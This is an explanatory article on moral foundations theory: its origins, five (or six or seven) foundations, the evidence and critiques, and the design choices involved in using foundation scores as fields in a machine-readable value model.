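# Moral foundations theory as a machine-readable value model

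## What moral foundations theory claims

Moral foundations theory is an account in social psychology of where moral judgements come from and why they differ between cultures and between people. According to the theory, humans share several inborn kinds of moral intuition, and every culture builds its own morality on them. Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist, and Craig Joseph, who studied how ideas of virtue vary between cultures, first published the theory in 2004. Haidt, Jesse Graham and other colleagues have worked on it since. The best-known version has five foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Haidt and his colleagues offer the theory as a description of how people judge, not as advice on how they should.

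Programmers and AI researchers have since borrowed the theory to build value models, which are explicit representations of what matters morally that a program can store, compare and compute with. Most writing about right and wrong can't be used this way as it stands, because a program has no obvious way to calculate the difference between two moral arguments. With the theory's five categories, a program can represent a person's moral outlook as a list of five numbers (a foundation profile), give a message one or more of five labels, and calculate the distance between any two profiles. A web app built on Ardag's *Moral Foundations Classifier* sorts text under all five foundations, each with a virtue side and a vice side.

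The theory's creators also wanted a short list of values, though for other reasons. *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009) presents the theory as one of several attempts to reduce the "panoply" of human values to a manageable set. The first paper on the theory described the mental mechanisms behind moral intuition as "little bits of input-output programming", where the inputs are things like a crying child and the outputs are flashes of feeling.

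### From one principle to five

Lawrence Kohlberg, who founded the modern psychology of morality in the late 1960s, thought that morality rested on one principle, justice. "Virtue is ultimately one, not many," he wrote. He gave young people moral dilemmas, such as whether Heinz should break into a pharmacy to steal the drug that would save his wife, and tracked how their reasons changed as they grew up. On his account, children learn what is fair by practising seeing things from other people's points of view. They pass through a stage at which they prize authority and group loyalty, which Kohlberg thought they should outgrow. At the highest stages, authority and loyalty matter only to the extent that they serve justice.

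Carol Gilligan objected in 1982 that there was also an ethic of care, which could not be derived from justice, and Kohlberg eventually agreed. His student Elliot Turiel limited the moral domain to justice, rights and welfare, and treated rules about dress or worship as social convention. The field now had two principles, justice and care, but both concerned the protection of individuals. To measure how settled this view had become, Haidt and Graham (2007), in *When Morality Opposes Justice*, had coders review four years of abstracts from the journal *Social Justice Research*. They found that 78% of the articles bore closely on fairness, 65% bore closely on harm or care, and only one article touched on purity.

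The anthropologist Richard Shweder worked in Bhubaneswar, in eastern India, where people treated many questions of food, sex, clothing and prayer as moral. He proposed three ethics, each based on a different picture of what the world contains. In the ethic of autonomy, the world consists of individuals with preferences, and morality protects their freedom to pursue them. In the ethic of community, it consists of families, tribes and institutions in which people hold positions, and the chief virtues are duty, respect and loyalty. In the ethic of divinity, it consists of souls housed in bodies, and morality guards the soul against degradation, so what someone eats can be a moral question even if it hurts nobody. Shweder objected that Kohlberg and Turiel had studied only the first ethic, the one that secular Westerners elaborate most.

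Alan Fiske, another anthropologist, argued that people judge morally with the same four "relational models" they use to run their relationships: communal sharing (the group pools what it has), authority ranking (people stand above or below one another), equality matching (favours and turns balance out) and market pricing (people trade at a rate). Haidt had worked with both Shweder and Fiske and tried to merge their schemes, but he could not, because Shweder had sorted what people say when they argue about morals and Fiske had sorted the relationships they have.

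Haidt and Joseph (2004), in *Intuitive ethics*, therefore started again from five works: two on human universals (Fiske's and one by Donald Brown), two on cultural variation (Shweder's, and a theory of values by Shalom Schwartz and Wolfgang Bilsky), and Frans de Waal's book on the building blocks of morality in other primates. From each they listed the kinds of social situation that people or chimpanzees react to as good or bad, then counted how many of the works included each kind. Suffering, reciprocity and hierarchy appeared in all five. Purity was not in all five, but they added it as a fourth because of research into disgust and bodily taboos.

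The 2004 paper lists four foundations. It mentions group loyalty as a foundation only in an endnote, as the most likely fifth, and its table lists loyalty as a virtue under hierarchy. By 2007 Haidt and Graham were treating group loyalty as a separate foundation. *Moral Foundations Theory* (Graham, Haidt and colleagues, 2013), the long statement of the theory, credits all five to the 2004 paper, which simplifies the history slightly.

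Haidt and his colleagues looked for moral concerns that appear widely across cultures and for which biologists had already published a plausible evolutionary explanation, and they built questionnaires afterwards. Earlier researchers, including Schwartz, had instead measured a wide range of values and used factor analysis, a statistical technique that groups questions that people tend to answer alike, to arrive at a short list. The number five therefore did not come from measurement, which matters for anyone who wants to use the list as a data structure. Haidt and his colleagues say that they do not know how many foundations there are, and Haidt has since suggested liberty as a sixth.

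### The four claims

In their 2013 chapter, Graham and colleagues reduce the theory to four claims and say that the theory would have to be abandoned if any one of them proved false.

The first is nativism, the claim that part of morality is innate. Innate here means "organized in advance of experience", which is weaker than fixed. Graham and colleagues borrow the psychologist Gary Marcus's image of genes writing a first draft of the mind, which experience then revises. They illustrate the claim with an experiment by Susan Mineka and Michael Cook on young rhesus monkeys that had no fear of snakes. After watching one video of an adult monkey recoiling from a plastic snake, the young monkeys feared snakes too. A video of an adult recoiling from plastic flowers did not make them fear flowers. The monkeys had to learn to fear snakes, but they were prepared to learn that fear and not a fear of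 flowers. Graham and colleagues expect morals to work the same way, so that children easily learn to seek revenge but learn to love their enemies only with great difficulty. They say this example is "probably" true but give no experimental evidence for it.

The 2004 paper had described the same idea in terms of modules, small specialised mechanisms that respond quickly to particular patterns. Researchers have long disputed whether the mind has modules, and the theory's developers have since withdrawn from that dispute. Haidt and Graham's account needs only "preparedness", a readiness to learn some lessons more easily than others, as the monkeys did.

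The second claim is that cultural learning revises the draft. A girl in a traditional Hindu household bows to elders, guests and gods throughout childhood, and as an adult she will start to bow without deciding to when she meets a respected politician. A girl from a secular American household gets no such practice and may grow up with little feel for rank. Both began with the same readiness to learn about authority. The word "foundation" comes from an analogy. Suppose visitors from space had left five stone platforms at each of a hundred sites around the world, and people had built on them ever since with local materials. Some societies would build one tall temple on a single platform and let the other four decay, while other societies would build a palace across all five. The platforms would limit what was easy to build, but nobody could work out their shape from a photograph of one site.

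The foundation a virtue rests on also depends on culture. Haidt and Joseph give the example of honour, which can mean integrity, based on reciprocity; chivalry, based on hierarchy; or chastity, based on purity. Loyalty to a friend likewise differs from loyalty to a general. A program that assigns the word "honour" to a single foundation therefore adopts one culture's meaning of it.

The third claim, intuitionism, comes from a model that Haidt published in 2001. He defined a moral intuition as a feeling of approval or disapproval that appears suddenly in the mind, without any awareness of having weighed evidence or drawn a conclusion. He argued that most moral judgement happens this way. On his website, he compares it to judging beauty, where people know what they think at once and make up the reasons when asked. Most people decide about Heinz and the drug within a second or two. American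 students who heard stories about a family eating its dead pet dog felt a flash of disgust and then struggled, "often comically" by Haidt and Joseph's account, to say what was wrong with it. Haidt's model allows for deliberate reasoning, but he argued that it seldom produces the judgement and that people mostly use it to defend their judgements to others, as a lawyer would.

Of the four claims, this one is the hardest to fit into a value model. In the theory, a foundation is a disposition to react, and it contains no rule that a person could state and a programmer could copy.

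The argument for pluralism, the claim that there is more than one moral foundation, is evolutionary. Natural selection produces a makeshift solution to each problem as it arises, rather than one tidy design, so a species that faced several recurring social problems should have several mechanisms for dealing with them. This argument supports the existence of several foundations much better than it supports any particular number.

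### The five foundations

According to the theory, each foundation evolved in response to a problem that human ancestors faced over a very long time. A foundation's original triggers are the things it evolved to detect, and its current triggers are the things that set it off today. (The 2004 paper used the anthropologist Dan Sperber's terms for these, "proper domain" and "actual domain".) The two can differ widely. The table follows the one in Graham and colleagues' 2013 chapter, with the names used before 2012 added in brackets.

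| Foundation | Problem | Original triggers | Current triggers | Emotions | Virtues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care/harm (Harm/care) | Protecting and raising children | One's own child in distress or need | Baby seals, cute cartoon characters | Compassion for the victim, anger at the culprit | Kindness, caring |
| Fairness/cheating (Fairness/reciprocity) | Gaining from two-way partnerships | Cheating, cooperation, deception | Marital fidelity, broken vending machines | Anger, gratitude, guilt | Justice, fairness, trustworthiness |
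| Loyalty/betrayal (Ingroup/loyalty) | Holding a coalition together | A threat or challenge to the group | Nations, sports teams | Pride in the group, rage at traitors | Patriotism, loyalty, self-sacrifice |
| Authority/subversion (Authority/respect) | Getting on with those above and below in a hierarchy | Signs of high or low rank | Bosses, respected professionals | Respect, fear | Deference, obedience |
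| Sanctity/degradation (Purity/sanctity) | Avoiding infectious disease | Waste products, diseased people | Immigration, sexual behaviour that people regard as deviant | Disgust | Chastity, piety, temperance, cleanliness |

Care is the easiest to follow from left to right. Human children are helpless for an unusually long time, and mothers who were quick to notice distress raised more of them. The mechanism responds to the look and sound of a needy child, so baby animals and stuffed toys with a child's proportions also trigger it, as do newspaper stories about adults suffering far away. People then gossip about who was cruel and who was kind, and develop a vocabulary of virtue and vice around the feeling. Some cultures, such as Buddhist ones, emphasize that vocabulary far more than others, such as classical Sparta.

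Fairness originates in exchange. An animal that gets angry at cheats and feels guilty about cheating will keep its partners without having to calculate each move. People today can feel the same anger at a vending machine that keeps their dollar and dispenses nothing. Haidt and Graham argue that some version of reciprocity is probably universal, but that equality of status or outcome is not, and that most traditional societies have not sought it.

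Moral foundations theory traces the loyalty foundation to competition between groups. Chimpanzee troops fight other troops for territory, and once humans had language and weapons, cohesive groups had an even greater advantage. Graham and colleagues point to the Robbers Cave study of the 1950s, in which Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues stirred up hostility between two groups of boys at a summer camp and then reduced it. Even sports teams and brands can trigger the foundation in their fans.

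Under the authority foundation, subordinates owe respect and obedience, and superiors owe protection and good leadership, so both rebels and despots violate it. Among other primates, rank depends heavily on force and fear, whereas people often defer willingly to someone they admire. They show the same disposition when they accept a court's rulings. Obedience is also the clearest example of a trait that groups judge differently. American social conservatives praise it as a virtue, while social liberals may see it as neutral or even as a vice.

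Sanctity's current triggers differ more from its original ones than any other foundation's do. Human ancestors came down from the trees, lived in denser groups and ate more meat, some of it scavenged, and all three changes exposed them to more parasites and infections. Disgust kept them away from corpses and excrement. Many cultures then extended it to food, sex and religious practice, and came to honour people who treat the body as a temple. In 2004 Haidt and Joseph listed taboo ideas as the modern trigger, naming communism and racism. By 2013 the listed triggers were immigration and deviant sexuality, which make the foundation look much more conservative than the earlier examples did.

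The older names for the foundations still appear in the tools. The scoring form that Graham, Haidt and Nosek (2008) issued with their *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* labels its columns Harm, Fairness, In-group, Authority and Purity, and code written from it will probably use those names for its variables. "Harm" is easy to misread. A high score in that column means that a person minds about harm a great deal, so it corresponds to care.

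### Individualizing and binding foundations

Haidt describes moral systems by their function, which is to hold selfishness in check so that people can live together. Societies commonly do this in two ways. They can protect individuals directly and teach people to respect one another's rights, or they can strengthen groups and tie people into roles and duties. In their 2009 paper, Graham and colleagues call care and fairness the individualizing foundations because they serve the first approach, and loyalty, authority and sanctity the binding foundations because they serve the second. The split closely follows Shweder's ethics. Care and fairness underlie the ethic of autonomy, while loyalty and authority underlie community and sanctity underlies divinity. In *Remapping the foundations of morality*, Zakharin and Bates (2021) also found support for the two groups as higher-level factors in questionnaire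 data from 11,496 people, although they divided the binding group differently.

The theory is best known for its claims about American politics. Haidt and Graham predicted that liberals, in the American sense of people on the left, would rely mainly on the two individualizing foundations, and that conservatives would rely on all five. Their first survey asked 1,613 visitors to a research website how relevant fifteen considerations were to deciding whether something was right or wrong, such as whether someone had been harmed, had betrayed a group, or had done something disgusting. Liberals gave more weight than conservatives to harm and fairness, and less to the other three foundations. People who placed themselves at the extreme conservative end rated all five about equally.

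The next three studies in the 2009 paper were two surveys and a count of words in sermons. In the first survey, 2,212 American volunteers agreed or disagreed with concrete moral statements, such as ones about soldiers obeying orders or teenage chastity. With age, gender, income and education held constant, the estimated relation between political identity and each foundation was −0.32 for care, −0.43 for fairness, 0.67 for loyalty, 0.62 for authority and 0.57 for sanctity, where 0 means no relation and positive numbers mean that conservatives scored higher. In the other survey, people said how much money they would want for breaking a taboo, such as kicking a dog in the head, renouncing their citizenship or accepting a blood transfusion from a child molester. Conservatives wanted more than liberals for violating the three binding foundations. But once the analysis controlled for religious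 attendance, they also wanted very slightly more for violating care and fairness, contrary to the prediction. The predicted pattern appeared in all the survey methods for the binding foundations, but was weaker for the individualizing ones.

The 2013 chapter adds a much larger set of answers, from volunteers on the researchers' own website. Among 80,322 Americans, conservatism correlated at −0.35 with care, −0.44 with fairness, 0.47 with loyalty, 0.56 with authority and 0.58 with sanctity. The average correlations across twelve countries and regions are weaker, at −0.20, −0.32, 0.37, 0.48 and 0.49, and in the small African sample the correlation with care is close to zero. The volunteers chose to take a morality quiz, so they are not a representative sample of any population, but the chapter reports the same pattern in a representative sample of US citizens.

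These are differences of degree. People across the spectrum rated care and fairness as highly relevant, and liberals did not, on average, dismiss the binding concerns altogether. The grouping also doesn't match the split between left and right everywhere, since socialist movements have often put the group first and libertarians on the right prize individual freedom. Haidt and Graham wrote that justice is half of morality for liberals and only a fifth for conservatives, but they explained in a footnote that they were counting kinds of concern and had no reason to think that each foundation accounts for 20% of a conservative's judgements. The fractions therefore should not be used as weights, and fairness might still matter most to conservatives.

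A profile is also only indirect evidence of the foundations. The 2009 paper says that "foundations are not values or virtues" but the psychological systems that make some values easier to learn than others. Nobody can observe those systems directly. A questionnaire records the finished morality of an adult who grew up in a particular place, and Graham and colleagues acknowledged in 2013 that "scored high" on a foundation is shorthand for saying that the person's morality, as they measure it, relies heavily on the virtues and concepts connected with that foundation.

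## Whether there are five foundations, and whether they are separate

A program needs a fixed list of categories before it can store one person's moral profile or compare it with another's, but Haidt and his colleagues left the number of foundations open. In 2007 they offered $1,000 to anyone who could show that a foundation was missing, that two of the five should be merged, or that one should be removed. The offer stood for two years. Nobody won the full prize, which required both a theoretical case and evidence, but three entrants won $500 each for proposing liberty, efficiency and ownership as extra foundations.

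### What counts as a foundation

Critics complained that the list was arbitrary, so in 2013 Graham and colleagues published five criteria, taking as their guide the psychologist Paul Ekman's criteria for basic emotions:

1. People commonly condemn others over the concern, even when the offence does not affect them. It should turn up in gossip.
2. The reaction comes quickly and with feeling.
3. The concern is widespread across cultures, though not necessarily universal. Hunter-gatherer societies count for more, because their way of life is closer to the one in which humans evolved.
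4. There is evidence of innate preparedness, ideally from other primates and from young children whom nobody has yet taught.
5. An evolutionary model explains what advantage the trait gave to those who had it.

Sanctity meets four of these fairly well. People condemn strangers for breaking taboos about food and sex, and stories about sexual deviance activate brain areas associated with emotion. Anthropologists have described purity rules in many societies, and biologists already had a model of disgust as a defence against infection. Sanctity has less support on preparedness. Graham and colleagues knew of no evidence that other primates feel disgust or avoid contamination, and of no research on purity in infants. Their closest evidence was "cooties", a game in which children pass an imaginary contagion to one another. Children start playing it at about seven or eight without encouragement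 from adults. This is weak evidence, because by that age adults have been telling them to wash their hands for years.

The evidence for fairness and authority had gaps too. Infants notice unfair sharing, but researchers dispute the experiments on fairness in other primates. Nobody had tested whether infants respond to rank, though other primates defer to it. In 2013, only care and loyalty had reasonably firm evidence from both infants and other primates. Graham and colleagues set no threshold for meeting their criteria, and expected some foundations to meet them more clearly than others. Stephen Butterfill, a philosopher who teaches the theory, questions in his lecture notes whether anything meets all five criteria, because the evidence that moral intuitions depend on feelings is mixed.

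A candidate that meets the criteria must also be distinct from the foundations already on the list. Graham and colleagues compared choosing foundations to counting planets, since millions of objects orbit the sun but astronomers call only a few of them planets. Similarly, many features of human nature affect moral judgement, and the researchers wanted the ones that best explain moral disagreement. The length of the list therefore depends partly on its purpose, and a designer with another purpose, such as dividing pay, could reasonably want a different list.

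### Liberty

John Jost, a political psychologist, won one of the $500 prizes for pointing out that the list omitted liberty and oppression. Data on libertarians strengthened his case. They valued liberty as an end in itself and cared less than other people about many of the concerns typical of liberals or conservatives, so a five-number profile made them appear to have little morality. Graham and colleagues also thought that liberty might explain people's anger at bullies and tyrants, which is hard to classify as a concern about fairness.

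Liberty may also need to be divided. Harper and Rhodes, two British psychologists, describe earlier research separating economic liberty, such as property rights, from lifestyle liberty, such as freedom from other people's social norms. Conservatives endorsed economic liberty more than lifestyle liberty, and liberals did the reverse. With a single liberty score, someone who wants lower taxes and someone who wants legal drugs could look identical.

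### Why fairness became two foundations

In 2013 Graham and colleagues rejected equality as a separate foundation. They thought it was a special case of equity, the principle that rewards should match contributions, so people who contribute equally should get the same. Several of the same researchers changed their minds in *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (2023), by Atari, Haidt and colleagues. (WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic, the kind of society psychologists have studied most.) The paper replaced fairness with two foundations: equality, which covers intuitions about equal treatment and equal outcomes, and proportionality, which covers intuitions about rewarding people according to their merit or contribution.

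Suppose Ana and Ben together earn $1,200 for a job on which Ana worked 30 hours and Ben worked 10. Under equality, each gets $600. Under proportionality, with hours as the measure of contribution, Ana gets $900 and Ben gets $300. If each had worked 20 hours, both principles would give the same $600 split, the special case Graham and colleagues had in mind. When the hours are unequal, a program with only a "fairness" field can label either division fair or unfair. Raising the weight on fairness does not help, because it strengthens the case for both divisions.

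An average hides the same disagreement between people. On a scale from 1 to 5, a manager who scores 5 for equality and 1 for proportionality averages 3, and so does a manager who scores 1 and 5, though the two would divide the money in opposite ways.

To test the split, Atari and colleagues wrote a new questionnaire, the MFQ-2, and gave it to 3,902 people in 19 countries. The correlation between equality and proportionality averaged 0.21, ranging from −0.04 in Belgium to 0.47 in the United Arab Emirates. In a further sample of 1,410 people, mostly Americans, it was 0.02, so how much an American cares about equal shares barely predicts how much they care about merit. Plenty of people endorse both. Equality was associated with left-wing views, and proportionality with right-wing views once the analysis controlled for the other foundations. *Moral foundations theory and its implications for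 the World Values Survey community* describes proportionality as more of a bridge between left and right, valued by both.

This is good evidence that a single fairness score mixes two different things, but weaker evidence that the MFQ-2 measures all of equality. All six of its equality questions are about money, resources or rewards. None covers equal treatment in court or an equal say in a decision, although the definition of equality includes equal treatment. Someone who cares strongly about equal rights but doesn't mind unequal incomes would get a low equality score.

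### Honour in Iran

Another candidate came from research in Iran. In 2020, Atari, Graham and Morteza Dehghani found that Iranians and Americans answered the original questionnaire too differently for their scores to be comparable. They then worked from the ground up, including by interviewing Iranians about what they regarded as moral, and identified *qeirat*, a form of honour with no exact English equivalent. It involves protecting loved or sacred people and things from intrusion, particularly female relatives, romantic partners, the wider family and the nation. The researchers built a 24-question scale for it, which correlated strongly with loyalty, authority and purity.

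Given those correlations, a designer could give *qeirat* its own field or represent it as a combination of high loyalty, authority and purity. The combination saves a field but loses what makes *qeirat* distinctive, because it would also describe a devout patriot who has no special feelings about guarding relatives. The MFQ-2 has no honour questions. Atari and colleagues list honour, liberty, honesty, ownership and efficiency among the candidates for which they still lack a measure that works across cultures.

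### The argument that everything is harm

Kurt Gray, Chelsea Schein and their colleagues argue that care/harm is the only foundation. In their account, people recognise immorality by comparing an act with a mental template of someone who intentionally causes harm and someone who suffers it. People who judge an act to be wrong also tend to perceive a victim, even where a psychologist sees none. They conclude that the "harmless wrongs" in experiments on loyalty and purity seem harmful to the people who condemn them.

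The writer Sam Harris made a similar point about desecrating a Qur'an. People who believe God wrote the book probably also believe that sacrilege will bring harm to them or their community, in this world or the next. If this is right, a value model needs only one moral field, perceived harm, plus a detailed record of what each person believes to be harmful. The model would then represent most disagreements between cultures as differences in belief rather than in values.

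Graham and colleagues replied that Gray's account stretches the word "harm" until it covers anything people think is bad. They also argued that people process different offences differently. Liane Young and Rebecca Saxe asked people to judge assault and incest, each committed either deliberately or by accident. Intent mattered a great deal for assault and much less for incest. If people judged both acts with a template built around intentional harm, intent should matter in both cases.

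Gray and his colleague Jonathan Keeney argued in 2015 that the purity scenarios psychologists use are often weirder than the harm scenarios, so a difference in how people judge the two sets may have nothing to do with purity. Their objection applies to experiments like this one, since accidental incest is certainly a strange scenario. But whatever explains the difference, a program that advises people would need to account for the fact that accidents excuse some offences more than others, which a single harm score can't represent.

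### Whether the foundations are innate

Christopher Suhler and Patricia Churchland accepted that morality has several sources but doubted the theory's account of where they come from. They argued that any claim about innate mental structure must fit the evidence from genetics, neurobiology and developmental psychology. They thought Haidt and his colleagues had not shown that the foundations fit this evidence, so they considered talk of innate modules "hand waving". They also asked why the list had these five entries and not, for example, industry and modesty.

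Graham and colleagues accepted developmental psychology as a fair test, which is why their criteria mention infants. They refused to look for genes, writing that in 2008 geneticists could not find a set of genes that explained even 5% of the variation in people's height, so nobody could expect to find the genes for loyalty. Geneticists have since explained far more of the variation in height, which weakens the comparison. Graham and colleagues also conceded that their account of modules had been vague in places.

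Twin studies can test for genetic influence without identifying specific genes. Kevin Smith and colleagues reported in 2016 that moral foundations were neither heritable nor stable over time in a sample of Australian twins. Haidt replied on the website for his book The Righteous Mind that the team's questionnaire for the first round, around 2008, was improvised, very short, and so poor that it measured almost nothing. If he is right, the study cannot show whether foundations are stable and provides little evidence about whether they are heritable.

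Five categories could be a convenient way to sort moral concerns in a value model even if children learn all of them from scratch. But in that case, a designer would lose the reason to expect the same categories to work everywhere.

### Morality as cooperation

Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues agree with Haidt that morality has several parts, but they derive the parts from the premise that morality consists of solutions to problems of cooperation. They use game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, to distinguish several such problems, each with its own solution. They therefore expect one type of morality for each problem. The seven types they list are family, group, reciprocity, bravery, respect, fairness and property. In their account, more complicated moral ideas are combinations of these, and dilemmas arise when two of them conflict,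 as when helping one's family means letting down one's group.

This method appeals to programmers because the theory itself generates the categories. It also has separate fields for family and group, and for reciprocity and the division of goods, which Haidt's list combines. It adds a field for property, which his list omits. This supports the anthropologist Polly Wiessner's observation, which won one of the 2007 prizes, that questions of ownership arise everywhere, even among the !Kung hunter-gatherers she studied.

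Atari and colleagues object that Curry's list omits purity. In their data, purity rose more steeply than any other foundation with a country's cultural distance from the United States, so omitting it would matter most in the places least studied by psychologists.

*Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 in the Turkish context* (2024) compares the two theories directly in a sample of 1,099 people in Türkiye. The MFQ-2 explained more of the variation in the study's other psychological measures. Curry's questionnaire better predicted what people did when real rewards were at stake, such as how generous or cooperative they were. These tests naturally favour a theory of cooperation, and concerns about purity have little chance to affect the results. But a designer who wants to predict how people will share or cooperate should take the result seriously.

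### Do people's answers fall into five groups?

If the foundations are separate, people's answers to loyalty questions should correlate more strongly with each other than with their answers to authority questions. Researchers test this with confirmatory factor analysis. They assign each question to a foundation, calculate the correlations this implies, and compare them with the observed ones. Two common measures of fit are the CFI, which measures how much better the model fits than one that assumes the questions are unrelated, and the RMSEA, which measures the remaining error. *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2 (MFQ-2) in Germany* (Musa, Müller and Hopp, 2026) uses the usual cutoffs: a CFI above 0.90 is acceptable and above 0.95 is good, while an RMSEA below 0.08 is acceptable and below 0.06 is good.

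Comparing groups of people requires more than good fit. The same questions must belong together in each group (configural invariance). Each question must also be tied to its foundation equally closely in every group (metric invariance), or correlations with the foundation will mean different things in different groups. Finally, people with the same underlying level of concern must give the same answers whichever group they belong to (scalar invariance). Otherwise, a higher average in Egypt than in Japan might only reflect how people in the two countries answer the questions.

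The original questionnaire has done poorly on these tests. In its first large study, a five-factor model fitted better than models with one or two factors, but most participants were educated white Americans. Five factors also fitted best in later studies in several countries, but the fit was well below the usual cutoffs. In Britain, Harper and Rhodes found that two factors, compassion and traditionalism, might account for the answers. Researchers could not measure the five foundations reliably among young Muslim adults in Punjab, Pakistan.

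The most striking failure came from a 20-question version of the questionnaire that psychologists gave to students in 27 countries. They first tried the five-factor model in nine of the countries, and in every one the calculated correlation between at least one pair of foundations was above 1, which is impossible. This tends to happen when a model has more categories than the answers can support. When the psychologists regrouped the questions based on the answers, only 10 of the 20 fitted best with the foundation they were supposed to measure. The regrouped model worked in six of the next nine countries, but in only two of the last nine. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a 2026 review, cites this study in concluding that evidence for the questionnaire's structure outside the West is limited.

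Doğruyol, Alper and Yilmaz (2019), in *The five-factor model of the moral foundations theory*, reached the opposite conclusion with the short questionnaire in 30 societies, finding the same five factors in both kinds of culture. Atari and colleagues object that dividing the world into two blocs is too crude, and it could hide differences between the countries in each bloc. Doğruyol and colleagues also found that the questions were tied to their foundations with different strengths in the two blocs, so even in this favourable result the five categories carry over between cultures better than the scores do.

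Differences within one country can matter as much. Don Davis, Kenneth Rice and colleagues compared Black and White Americans in two samples, the second of 490 people. The questions were tied to the foundations equally strongly in both groups, but the scores did not reach scalar invariance, so the groups' averages could not be safely compared. The link between conservatism and the binding foundations, especially authority and purity, was also weaker among Black participants. Zakharin and Bates cite a later meta-analysis in which each of the five foundations had a correlation close to zero with political orientation in Black samples. Davis and Rice still called the theory "a useful framework", according to PsyPost. But software that guesses people's politics from their foundation profile, or the reverse, would make systematic errors about Black Americans.

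Purity is especially hard to separate from religion. One of the original purity questions asked whether someone had acted in a way that God would approve of. An atheist who calls this irrelevant is reporting disbelief, and may care a great deal about purity in other ways. Atari and colleagues removed the question from the MFQ-2, but purity scores on the new version still correlated at 0.72 with religiosity in their mostly American sample. A purity field will therefore often roughly indicate whether someone is religious.

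Some of the original questionnaire's problems came from its format. Half the questions ask how relevant a concern is to moral judgement, and half ask for agreement with a statement. Wormley, Scott and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Morality*, analysed answers from 464,229 people and found that their model fitted much better once it allowed for the two formats. Poor fit can therefore occur even if the foundations are separate. Zakharin and Bates obtained good fit with the same questionnaire by increasing the number of categories to seven, separating loyalty to one's clan from loyalty to one's country, and purity from sanctity. Their model also fitted well in four further samples with a total of 9,225 people.

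The MFQ-2 does better. When all 19 countries were pooled and questions could relate to more than one foundation, six factors gave a CFI of 0.979 and an RMSEA of 0.024. A stricter test that fitted the model across the separate countries gave a CFI of 0.896, just under the usual minimum, and a good RMSEA of 0.052. The Turkish researchers, working independently, also found that six factors fitted very well. Averages were comparable between countries for every foundation except purity. The least consistent question asked whether people should treat the body as a temple, an idea Haidt and his colleagues have long used to explain sanctity. Answers were more closely tied to authority than to purity.

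The six-foundation model fits well, but its foundations are not all equally separate. In the mostly American sample, MFQ-2 loyalty scores correlated at 0.70 with loyalty on the old questionnaire and at 0.67 with authority. Loyalty and authority are almost interchangeable by that measure, while equality and proportionality, which used to share a field, are unrelated. Ravi Iyer, one of the theory's developers, had asked in 2009 whether loyalty and authority should merge. Atari and colleagues also found little support across countries for the larger division into individualizing and binding foundations. When they mapped how the six foundations related to one another, they found a single cluster in 16 of the 19 countries. The foundations split roughly as the theory predicts only in Ireland and New Zealand. In Peru they split differently, with equality and purity on one side.

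All these tests concern how answers vary from person to person. Loyalty and authority could depend on different psychological mechanisms and still be correlated if the same families and churches teach both.

### Five, six or seven fields

At least five different lists are now available, and two of them have six entries.

| List | Fields | Equal shares and merit |
|---|---|---|
| Original five | Care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity | Both under fairness |
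| Six, with liberty | The original five and liberty | Fairness mainly means merit |
| Six, in the MFQ-2 | Care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority, purity | Separate |
| Seven, from Zakharin and Bates | Care, fairness, clan loyalty, country loyalty, hierarchy, purity, sanctity | Both under fairness |
| Seven, from Curry | Family, group, reciprocity, bravery, respect, fairness, property | No field reserved for merit |

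A designer who chooses the original five foundations can use the older questionnaires and tools, but the fairness field does not specify how to divide Ana and Ben's money. The MFQ-2 list fixes that problem and has the best evidence across countries, but it has no field for liberty, so it will describe libertarians badly. Adding liberty to the original five describes libertarians better, but it leaves the fairness problem unsolved and has weaker evidence across countries. The seven fields from Zakharin and Bates suit a program that must distinguish devotion to family from patriotism. Musa and colleagues plan to test a similar division of loyalty, into group and country, in Germany. Curry's seven fields suit a program about sharing and cooperation, but it would have to record an objection to sacrilege as disrespect or disloyalty, or leave it out.

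Changing the list of foundations later is hard because existing scores can't always be converted. A program can approximate the original five foundations from an MFQ-2 profile by averaging equality and proportionality, but it cannot recover those two scores from a single fairness score. The average also differs from the original fairness score, which correlated at only 0.33 with equality and 0.20 with proportionality. Every stored profile therefore needs a note of which list and which questionnaire produced it. The label "six foundations" is not enough, because a six-foundation list may either add liberty to the original five or split fairness into equality and proportionality.

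## Foundations as scores for people and for language models

Psychologists turn a person's moral outlook into a foundation profile by asking questions, giving each answer a number and averaging the numbers. The averages are easy to calculate, but it is harder to say what they measure, especially when the respondent is a language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text.

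### From thirty answers to five numbers

The original MFQ has 30 scored questions, reprinted in full in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025). In the first half, respondents rate how relevant each of 15 considerations is to their judgments of right and wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). One consideration for care is whether someone was cruel. In the second half, they rate how much they agree with 15 statements, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One statement for authority is that all children need to learn respect for authority. Each foundation has three questions in each half, and its score is the mean of the six answers.

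Here are the answers of an imaginary respondent, Maya.

| Foundation | Relevance answers | Agreement answers | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 5, 4, 5 | 4, 5, 1 | 24 | 4.0 |
| Fairness | 4, 5, 5 | 4, 3, 1 | 22 | 3.7 |
| Loyalty | 1, 3, 3 | 2, 4, 2 | 15 | 2.5 |
| Authority | 2, 1, 3 | 4, 0, 2 | 12 | 2.0 |
| Purity | 1, 2, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 6 | 1.0 |

Five of Maya's care answers are 4 or 5. The sixth is a 1, because she disagrees that it can never be right to kill a human being. She may be thinking of self-defence, but the answer lowers her care score from 4.6 to 4.0, the same score as someone who answered 4 to everything. Her loyalty score of 2.5 includes a 4 for standing by family members who have done wrong and a 1 for whether an action showed love for one's country. A patriot with little feeling for family could reverse those two answers and get the same score.

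None of the 30 questions is reverse-scored, so a higher answer always means a higher score. Someone who tends to agree with whatever they read will score high on all five foundations. A program can correct for this by subtracting each person's overall average (2.6 for Maya) from each of their scores. But after this correction, someone who cares intensely about all five foundations looks the same as someone who cares about none.

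Another weakness of the relevance questions is that they measure how much a consideration matters but not in which direction. One such consideration is whether someone conformed to the traditions of society. A rebel who thinks less of conformists could truthfully rate this as extremely relevant, and would gain points for authority.

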